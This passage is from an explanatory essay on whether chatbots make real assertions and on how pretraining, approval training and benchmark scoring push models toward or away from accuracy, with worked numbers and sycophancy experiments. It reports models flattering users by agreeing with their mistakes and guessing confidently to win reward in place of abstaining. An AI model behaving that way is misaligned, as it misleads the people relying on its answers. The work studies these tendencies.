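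A model that has only been pretrained fails the first condition, since its outputs are at most supposed to be probable. Butlin and Viebahn allow that later training for correctness or "groundedness" (roughly, staying within what the sources support) may give a model descriptive functions. Here they agree with those who think training can make accuracy part of a system's purpose. But they argue that such a model still cannot assert, because it fails the second condition.

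Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out what Butlin and Viebahn mean by being open to sanction:

1. The asserter's audience keeps track of how credible it is.
2. The asserter is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the asserter.

Chatbots meet the first condition, since users notice which ones get things wrong. Some may meet the second, because human judgements of their credibility shape them during training. Butlin and Viebahn think that even advanced chatbots fail the third. They offer no full theory of what makes something bad for a system, but they suggest that the system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. The journal accepted their paper in April 2024, so they were judging the models of that time. Newer models are far more capable, but a system can improve that way without coming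 to care about anything.

The third condition requires a social stake. A pharmacist who gives bad advice is probably not risking her life, but she may lose her customers' trust, her good name or her licence, and she cares about these. Linguists who study conversation have a similar idea. Schlangen (2025) argued in a keynote lecture that a commitment is not a commitment if breaking it can have no consequences, and his examples of consequences range from mild annoyance to the loss of one's freedom. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* expresses its author's wish that people stake some reputation on what they publicly assert.

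### Why retraining and withdrawal are not sanctions

Suppose the woman has a bad night and then learns that the answer was wrong. She can tell the chatbot, press the thumbs-down button, cancel her subscription or complain to a newspaper. If enough people do the same, the company may lose users, withdraw the model or retrain it. These look like sanctions, so Butlin and Viebahn need a reason to say they are not.

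Loss of users is the easiest case, since it costs the company money but doesn't change the model. Withdrawal is similar, since there is no evident sense in which the over-agreeable GPT-4o was worse off after OpenAI withdrew it.

Retraining is a harder case because it changes the model itself in response to its mistakes. Butlin and Viebahn respond with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, since people keep track of its reliability and it responds to what they find. Yet it seems wrong to say that they are punishing the thermometer, or that it had been asserting the temperature. Butlin and Viebahn say this is because it has nothing to lose.

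How much this matters depends on what sanctions are for. If they exist to make speakers more accurate, retraining can do that too, and perhaps better, since people often respond to a loss of trust by hiding their mistakes. But sanctions also hold a speaker answerable to the person she misled. If the pharmacist misleads a customer, the customer has a complaint against her, and she owes the customer an explanation. Retraining a system does not resolve a complaint of this kind, just as recalibrating a thermometer does not make amends to someone who caught a cold after relying on its reading.

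Companies are a problem for the third condition. People accuse a company of lying in its prospectus and punish it by selling its shares, although nobody thinks the company has feelings to hurt. Butlin and Viebahn could say that the company's losses are really losses to its owners and staff. That seems right, but the same reasoning suggests that a chatbot's statements might be assertions by the people behind it.

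A dying man who names his attacker is less of a problem for this condition. Nobody will be able to hold his words against him, but he still meets the condition because it requires only that an asserter be the kind of being others can hold to account.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that people in a conversation keep score of who has committed themselves to what. On this view, being answerable is a status people give one another, and a system's inner capacities matter less. The paper concludes that accountability cannot pass to machines. But if people confer this status, why could they not confer it on a chatbot, as the law conferred a kind of standing on companies? The likely answer is that scorekeeping has to be reciprocal, with each party able to hold the other to account, so at least some facts about the chatbot still matter.

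### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne think the evidence for and against chatbots making assertions is too good to dismiss on either side. Chatbots have the function of being informative, at least after suitable training, and they seem to do different things with their sentences, such as warning, recommending and making up stories. People don't fault a chatbot's short story for being false. Chatbots can also defend a claim when challenged, and withdraw it when they can't. But assertion seems to require understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds and openness to sanction, which chatbots may lack.

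Williams and Bayne answer the question by comparing chatbots with toddlers. Asked what she did today, a small child says "zoo!", and it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. They call her a proto-asserter, because what she does has only some of the features of assertion, and some of those only in part. They argue that chatbots are proto-asserters too, but with a different mix of features. For example, a chatbot conforms to the norms of assertion better than a toddler does, though the toddler may be closer to full assertion overall.

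Part of Williams and Bayne's evidence comes from experiments by Marks and Tegmark on two models from the LLaMA family. Certain directions in the models' internal activity tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Williams and Bayne infer that models may have states somewhat like beliefs. They are more cautious about models' grasp of other people's minds, which studies have found to be brittle.

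One worry is that the self-calibrating thermometer also has some features of assertion, so it too might count as a proto-asserter. A defender could reply that it has too few, since it cannot defend a reading or tell a story. Another objection, from Green and Michel, is that nothing can be partly a speech act, because one either promises or does not.

The missing feature may be the one the woman with the headache needs. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that losing credibility isn't bad for a small child in any robust sense either. But a child has parents who answer for her, and she will normally grow up to answer for herself. It is also much easier to imagine half understanding "dinosaur" than to say what being half answerable for a false statement would be.

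### Pretending that the chatbot speaks

Fintan Mallory would say that the chatbot asserts nothing and that its users need not be confused. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this for a kind of delusion. Mallory thinks she could have imagined a listener while knowing that there was none.

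People can learn real facts from make-believe. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener pretends that Italy is a boot and learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks that people learn from chatbots in much the same way, and compares chatbots to scientific instruments. Whether to believe what one learns then depends on how reliable the particular chatbot is, as with any instrument.

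Mallory adopts this view because major theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless. Grindrod, and Stone and Stojnić, give good reasons to doubt that they are meaningless. But one could accept that the words have their ordinary meaning and pretend only that somebody is asserting them. Williams and Bayne object that, on Mallory's view, a chatbot is not deeply different from a calculator, just a better prop. It is also doubtful that the woman is pretending, since she may never have asked herself whether anyone was telling her anything.

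### Whether assertion requires caring about the listener

Chatbots lack a different kind of concern on Mahrad Almotahari's account. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, builds on Paul Grice's view that conversation is a cooperative activity. A speaker has "discursive respect" if she is disposed to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and to speak accordingly. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

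1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models cannot have it.
3. So they cannot be cooperative speakers.
4. Asserting something requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models cannot assert anything.

Almotahari supports step 2 with a point about fairness. If one partner in a joint activity respects the other, the other ought to return that respect, and takes advantage of her if he doesn't. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect too. Almotahari thinks users owe chatbots no such respect, and infers that chatbots have none for their users.

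This is unlikely to persuade anyone who shares Anthropic's concern for the possible wellbeing of its models, since they will regard what users owe a chatbot as an open question. Step 5 is also open to challenge, because a witness who despises the lawyer questioning him can still tell the court what he saw. Almotahari would set this witness aside as an imperfect case, on the grounds that we learn what assertion is from pure cases, as we learn what gold is from pure samples. But courts rely on such witnesses daily, and their testimony seems to be a clear case of assertion.

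Still, Almotahari's requirement differs from Butlin and Viebahn's. A pharmacist on her last day before retirement may no longer need to protect her reputation but still want her customer to be safe. She would have a reason to be accurate that didn't depend on what she would lose if the customer came to harm.

### Assertion by proxy

If the chatbot cannot be answerable for what it says, perhaps the company can. In 2013 Philip Nickel compared machine speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. Green and Michel describe a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines that the department implicitly endorses. On this view, the developer or whoever deploys the system has the stake that the chatbot lacks, because they can lose money and trust.

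The police department has agreed in advance to take responsibility for each fine. It is less clear who takes responsibility for a general-purpose chatbot's sentences, which no employee has seen and which may be on subjects no employee has considered. Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty, which Williams and Bayne report. If a person reads out someone else's script, the script's author makes the assertion. If she is a spokeswoman who chooses her own words, she makes assertions herself about what her employer thinks, and people can hold her to them. A chatbot fits neither case, because it does more than read out a script and, if their earlier argument is right, has too little at stake to make assertions as a spokeswoman does.

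In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that proxies therefore leave a gap in responsibility. People normally hold someone responsible for what he could control or foresee, and nobody at the company controlled or foresaw this answer. Philosophers have described such gaps for self-driving cars, but Löhr thinks those that arise from speech are special because assertions create obligations to particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes it to that friend to be right, and owes her an apology or an excuse if he is wrong.

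Chatbots readily apologise, but Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that these apologies are bullshit. An apology, they say, expresses remorse, takes responsibility and repairs trust, whereas a chatbot apologises because people in its training text did. Löhr sees only two options. Either chatbots do not really speak, which would leave people without words for what chatbots are doing, or people must broaden their notion of responsibility to cover machines. Löhr prefers the second.

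The gap may be narrower than Löhr suggests. The company could not have foreseen the answer about these two medicines, but it could have foreseen that some answers about medicines would be wrong. Similarly, a water company cannot predict which pipe will burst, but it still has to inspect its pipes and compensate the people it floods. The law could treat a chatbot's developer in the same way without settling who asserted what. The woman could then complain to the developer, though about a faulty product rather than a broken promise.

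### Asserting only what a system can certify

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) leaves open what chatbots are and proposes restricting what they may say. The proposal is inspired by L. E. J. Brouwer, the mathematician who held that nobody is entitled to assert a mathematical claim without a construction that proves it. In areas where mistakes can damage people's health, liberty or similar interests, Jülich would allow an AI system to assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, such as a set of cited records and a computation that others can check. The public must be able to inspect and challenge the certificate. Without one, the system must answer "Undetermined".

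High confidence is not a certificate, although a measure of confidence may form part of one. A chatbot that is 96 per cent sure about the medicines would still have to show why. Its answer would also depend on the date, because a new study can remove the support for a claim the system was entitled to make last year.

Jülich supports the third answer with a simple argument. If a system answered every question in some area with "yes" or "no", and gave a sound certificate for each answer, anyone could settle any question in the area by asking the system. So if the area contains even one question that the system cannot settle, such as whether two medicines that nobody has studied together are safe to combine, it must sometimes either answer without a certificate or decline to answer. Adjusting how confident the system must be before it answers cannot remove this choice.

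"Asserted" is a label for a claim with adequate public support, so a system's claim could receive it without the system meeting Butlin and Viebahn's second condition. That support might help the woman with the headache more than a speaker with something to lose would, because she could show the cited studies to a pharmacist, who might notice that they left out people with weak kidneys. But "Undetermined" doesn't much help someone who has to decide tonight, and a company that loses customers by giving that answer has a reason to accept weaker certificates. Whoever sets the standard for certificates would therefore need to have something to lose when they are wrong.

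## What training objectives reward, worked out in numbers

Each stage of training has an objective, a formula that turns a model's outputs into a score. One can calculate from the formula which behaviour would score best, and compare that behaviour with being accurate about the world. The calculation shows which way training pushes a model, but only experiments can establish how far real models have moved.

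### Predicting what people wrote

In pretraining the score is a loss, so lower is better. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

*L* = E[−ln *q*(*x*)]

Here *q*(*x*) is the probability the model gave a text *x*, and E is an average over texts, weighted by how often people write them. The formula also works for a single token or a single claim. A model that gave probability 1 to what came next has a loss of 0, and one that gave it probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.61 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

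Suppose that 70 per cent of the texts that discuss the woman's two medicines state a popular falsehood, that they are safe together, and 30 per cent state the truth. Suppose also that nothing earlier in a text gives away which claim is coming. The expected losses are then:

- 70 per cent on the falsehood and 30 on the truth: −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats
- 99 per cent on the falsehood: −0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.39 nats
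- 99 per cent on the truth: −0.7 ln 0.01 − 0.3 ln 0.99 ≈ 3.23 nats

The 70/30 split gives the lowest loss. If *q* is the probability on the falsehood, the slope of the loss is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7. Near-certainty about the truth gives a loss more than five times as large as matching the texts does, and more than twice as large as near-certainty about the falsehood does.

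The result is different if the earlier text indicates whether a true or false statement will follow. Suppose all the falsehoods come from forums and all the true statements from pharmacology textbooks, and the two sources are easy to tell apart. A model that predicts the falsehood in forums and the truth in textbooks can bring its loss close to zero. To do that, it has to learn the truth about the medicines, which may be part of why pretraining produces models that encode so much factual information. But it also has to learn the falsehood, and which one it produces depends on the kind of document it is continuing, because the loss rewards accurate prediction of the text.

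### Errors from error-free text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a pretrained model would still produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even if the forums were removed from its training data. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Their proof relates writing statements to the simpler task of judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution, and are all valid, while the other half are random picks from the plausible errors. The model takes the test by means of the probabilities it gives to statements. If there are |*E*| possible errors, it classes a statement as valid when its probability is above 1/|*E*|, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

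err ≥ 2 × err<sub>test</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where err is the probability that the model writes an error, err<sub>test</sub> is its error rate on the test, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it classes as valid with the share of those statements in the training distribution.

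Suppose a model knows nothing about the birthdays of a group of people and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each person. There are 364 false statements for every true one, so each statement's probability falls just below the threshold and the model classes them all as errors. It therefore gets the valid half of the test wrong, so err<sub>test</sub> is one half, and δ is zero because the model classes nothing as valid. The bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7 per cent.

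The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible statements and error-free training text. It is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect that. The size of δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss as the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold are scaled up or down. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training can still reduce it.

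A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated. One that replies "I don't know" to everything never errs, but its δ is large because people write many other things. OpenAI's post about the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain.

A second theorem covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. It gives a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate for such facts, roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has caught many species only once, there are probably many more she has not caught. So if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023)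 proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

The guaranteed 20 per cent is approximate, and the corrections to it can be sizeable. With *N* training statements, the theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, δ, and a small term for the number of wrong answers. Leaving out δ, these corrections reduce the guarantee to about 8 per cent for a million birthday statements and about 18 per cent for 100 million.

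The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since the training text mentions them repeatedly. It fits invented book and article references less well, because authors advertise their work in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from how a network stores titles. An interaction between two medicines that appears in a single case report might fall under either explanation. It may also be easier to work out than a birthday, because pharmacology has patterns.

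### Pleasing a rater

Training for approval usually maximises an objective of this form:

*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The chatbot π gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and the score *r* is a proxy for the raters' approval. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has drifted from the starting model π₀. It is the average of ln(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)) over the chatbot's own responses. β sets how strongly drift is penalized.

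Suppose a model is 55 per cent sure that the two medicines are safe together, and that this figure is well calibrated. Raters approve 90 per cent of confident answers that are true, 60 per cent of confident answers that are false, and 50 per cent of hedged answers. If the reward is simply the chance of approval, the model can expect:

- for a confident answer, 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.765
- for a hedged answer, 0.5

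The confident answer earns much more than the hedged one. It would earn more at any level of belief, because even a confident answer that is certainly false earns 0.6. If the raters caught every falsehood, the confident answer would earn only 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, slightly less than the hedged one.

With these numbers, if raters approve a fraction *f* of confident falsehoods, hedging earns more approval than answering confidently only when 0.495 + 0.45*f* is below 0.5, so *f* must be below about 1 per cent. Making raters better at spotting mistakes would therefore do little unless they also approved more honest hedges. If they approved 70 per cent of hedged answers, hedging would earn more approval as long as they approved fewer than about 46 per cent of confident falsehoods.

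The drift penalty weakens these effects by keeping the chatbot close to the starting model, whether that model's habits were good or bad, so it doesn't make the chatbot more truthful. The best-scoring chatbot's probability of giving each response is the starting probability times exp(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the confident and hedged answers half the time each. With the lenient raters, training for approval would raise the confident share to about 93 per cent if β = 0.1, but only to about 57 per cent if β = 1. With perfect raters and β = 0.1, the confident share would fall only to about 49 per cent, so training would barely favour the hedged answer.

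The figures for the raters are invented, and real developers train on scores from a reward model, which may differ from approval rates. More generally, if raters approve a share *a* of true confident answers, *f* of false confident answers and *h* of hedges, a confident answer is more likely to be approved than a hedge when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f* > *h*, where *p* is the model's chance of being right. The facts about the medicines affect approval only through the difference between *a* and *f*.

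### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Training for correctness removes the lenient rater, but in its simplest form it gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, score answers the same way. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know". Answering therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. Even guessing a random day of the year, which is right only once in 365 times, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

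Kalai and colleagues think this helps to explain why hallucinations persist through the later stages of training. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined marked answers simply right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, scores replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* as a revision of an earlier paper, reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point, each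 error lost one and declining scored zero, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

### A penalty that makes guessing stop paying

The remedy is to charge for errors. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost *L*. Answering has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is above zero when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

For answering to raise the expected score only when confidence exceeds *t*, the penalty *L* must satisfy *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*, so *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). At exactly 75 per cent confidence, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so the model neither gains nor loses on average by answering.

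| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score for answering at 55% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A benchmark can get the same effect without negative marks by giving *t* points for abstaining and none for an error. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and that the field should do this in its main benchmarks as well as in special tests for hallucination. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be, and a wrong capacity limit for a lift is more serious than an invented acronym. If the question states the rule, the field doesn't have to agree on one threshold for everything.

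They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, for example from 71 to 61 per cent for Gemini, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 stated in the question, the safeguard raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also helped the other three. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

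### Rewarding an honest probability

A threshold only determines whether the model answers. The woman might prefer to hear how likely it is that the medicines are safe together, and a different kind of score can reward a model for reporting that probability accurately.

Let *y* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c* be the confidence that the model states. The Brier score is (*c* − *y*)², and lower is better. If the answer's real chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

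*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model's choice of *c* affects only the first term, which is smallest when *c* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. At *p* = 0.55, stating 55 per cent gives an expected score of 0.2475, while stating 99 per cent gives 0.4411. The property depends on squaring the distance between *c* and *y*. With the plain distance, stating 55 per cent would give an expected score of 0.495 and stating 100 per cent would give 0.45, so the model would score better by exaggerating its confidence.

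Cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule, which is why pretraining tends to produce calibrated predictions, though only about which words come next. The thresholds of Kalai and colleagues are closely related to the Brier score. On the scale where abstaining earns *t*, a model loses *t* by answering wrongly instead of abstaining, and 1 − *t* by abstaining when it would have been right. If it answers whenever *c* is above *t*, its average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is *c*²/2 for a wrong answer and (1 − *c*)²/2 for a right one, which is half the Brier score. An honest probability therefore lets a model decide well whether to answer at any threshold.

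A Brier score alone would not make a model knowledgeable, since a model can earn a perfect one by giving absurd answers and stating 0 per cent confidence in them. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract it from the ordinary mark for correctness:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

With an honest *c*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right. The same provably holds for any bounded proper scoring rule. It fails for the logarithmic rule, which is unbounded. At *p* = 0.55, an honest model's expected reward would be about −0.14, while a deliberately false answer with 0 per cent confidence would earn 0. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

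Unlike the others, this objective rewards the chatbot more for telling the woman "55 per cent" than for giving a flat yes or staying silent. She can weigh that figure against how bad a reaction would be.

### Objections and newer benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to what models could not learn and partly to marking that rewards guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their analysis does not separate these causes empirically. The theorems show that guessing scores well under the usual marking, but not how much of a particular model's guessing results from that marking.

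Stating the rule may not be enough either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, followed a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should have increased abstentions, lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Moon also supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so that the models only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule sharply.

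These models are small, and the four larger ones that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. But size is unlikely to be the full explanation. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) put 1,273 medical questions to 11 models under five penalty conditions and recorded no abstentions, although the models got between 6 and 36 per cent of the questions wrong. Some of the models did abstain on harder science questions. GPT-4o, for instance, declined about 21 per cent when an error carried a 100-point penalty. Telling a finished model about a penalty is different from training it under one.

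*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to withhold. In the paper's simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25 per cent error rate, reducing errors to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the correct answers, which developers are often unwilling to do.

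The Brier score does take this into account. Suppose a second model assigns 90 per cent confidence to half its answers and 30 per cent to the other half, and is right at those rates. It also gets 60 per cent right overall, but its average Brier score is 0.15, against 0.24 for the model that always assigns 60 per cent. So the objective rewards telling good answers from bad, but no objective can supply the information a model would need to do it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) similarly objects that calibration does not correct a mistaken picture of the world.

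Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge instead of abstaining, and that each hedge match how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. That seems more achievable, since it requires a model to be accurate only about itself. But a chatbot that had learned the popular falsehood about the medicines and repeated it every time would meet this standard and still mislead the woman. The researchers call such cases honest mistakes and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge.

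Some newer benchmarks penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which cites Kalai and colleagues, subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the number of questions. Abstaining scores zero, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 50 per cent. The "net score" that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6 follows the same rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that look up documents before they answer, deducts 4 points per error, which raises the confidence threshold to 80 per cent. It does not tell the systems about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold. That was reasonable, since people rarely state a threshold when they ask chatbots questions, as Kalai and colleagues concede.

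*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four well-known older tests, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, for still giving no credit for abstaining. It adds that reforming a benchmark changes what training rewards only if developers also use that benchmark for training.

### Whose reward it is

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff on an exam. A student bluffs because she wants the marks, but nothing in the formula makes the chatbot benefit from the 0.765 that a confident answer gets from lenient raters. Even when a question specifies a 3-point penalty for errors, no one takes anything away from the model after a wrong answer.

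Developers care about the marks because they want their models to rank well, so a safeguard that lowers accuracy is a problem for the company that has to publish the score. Much of what is called an incentive in the argument therefore acts on people, who respond by choosing one version of a model over another.

Even when a score reaches someone who wants it, the formula doesn't show her motives. A weather forecaster whose pay depends on her Brier score does best by giving honest probabilities. She may do so for the money or because she worries about fishermen, and her forecasts could be the same either way. To tell which, one would have to change her pay and see whether her forecasts changed.

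An objective therefore shows which behaviour training reinforces, but not whether the system values that behaviour. If training under a Brier score led the chatbot to tell the woman "55 per cent", the formula would help to explain that answer, just as the lenient raters' approval would help to explain a confident "yes".

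## Experiments on training for approval and training for correctness

### Mistakes left over from predicting text

A model trained for one task and used for another may make mistakes that reflect the first task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, borrow this reasoning from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, related birds that depend much less on buried food. Language models are pretrained to predict text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

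One such task is deciphering rot-13, a simple code in which each letter stands for the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so every message has exactly one correct reading. GPT-4 deciphered 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. It put reversed lists of words back in order 97 per cent of the time when the result was a probable sentence, and 53 per cent when it was not.

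The wrong answers are more informative than the scores. The researchers changed single words in ordinary sentences, encoded the altered sentences and asked the models to decode them. When the message was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the original sentence more often than the altered one. With a rarer code that shifts letters by 10 places, GPT-4 sometimes answered with an unrelated famous quotation, such as the opening of "To be or not to be".

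GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks. It was right a third of the time when multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The results for sorting make it less likely that the rare tasks were simply harder. Internet text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse order. Ascending and descending order are about equally common, and its scores for sorting numbers were 82 and 80 per cent.

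Those models are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems. It did about as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones. On ciphers, its accuracy fell from 92 per cent for the most probable answers to 47 per cent for the least probable. It was far more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but its accuracy fell slightly more between them, by 45 points against GPT-4's 38. It also tended to use more tokens in its working when the answer was improbable.

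Reasoning models have improved a great deal since 2024 and may now decipher such codes easily, but a high score alone would not show that the preference for probable text has gone. o1-preview showed no sign of it on easy sorting tasks. It did clearly worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order only when every word in the list began with "i".

The task was to decode the text as written, and the models' errors tend to be the kind that pretraining would encourage. They are understandable errors, since most people who read about "a bridge of their owl" would assume a typing error and would usually be right. Reinforcement learning with a different standard seems to have weakened this tendency without removing it. This is an inference from comparing finished models, since nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company trained o1. If it is right, a chatbot answering questions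 about medicines is most likely to be wrong when the truth is an unusual exception to something people often write.

### Whether approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with their mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it. They asked factual questions, sometimes adding a tentative opinion about the answer. Suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27 per cent, with the largest drop in Llama 2. They also challenged correct answers by saying that they didn't think that was right and asking whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

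In another test, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants often repeated the mistake, although each could name the right poet when asked directly. A lack of knowledge cannot explain the mistake, so it is better evidence than an ordinary wrong answer that something other than accuracy shaped the reply.

Sharma and colleagues suspected that raters favoured replies that agreed with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic, had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Being truthful also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred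 by more than about 6 per cent.

The researchers also examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For 266 misconceptions, they compared its scores for three replies: a persuasive endorsement of the mistake, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The endorsement scored higher than the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher in 45 per cent of cases. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. A true answer could apparently win approval if it came with an explanation and the rater could follow the subject.

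Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers drew up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, two of the three kinds they measured became less common. Some kinds became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so training for approval cannot have been the only cause.

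*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt that it was. It re-examines three collections of human preferences, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, with a grader that takes into account whether the user's claim is valid. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A rater who rewards agreement when the user is right is rewarding accuracy, and a count of agreeable answers would not show this.

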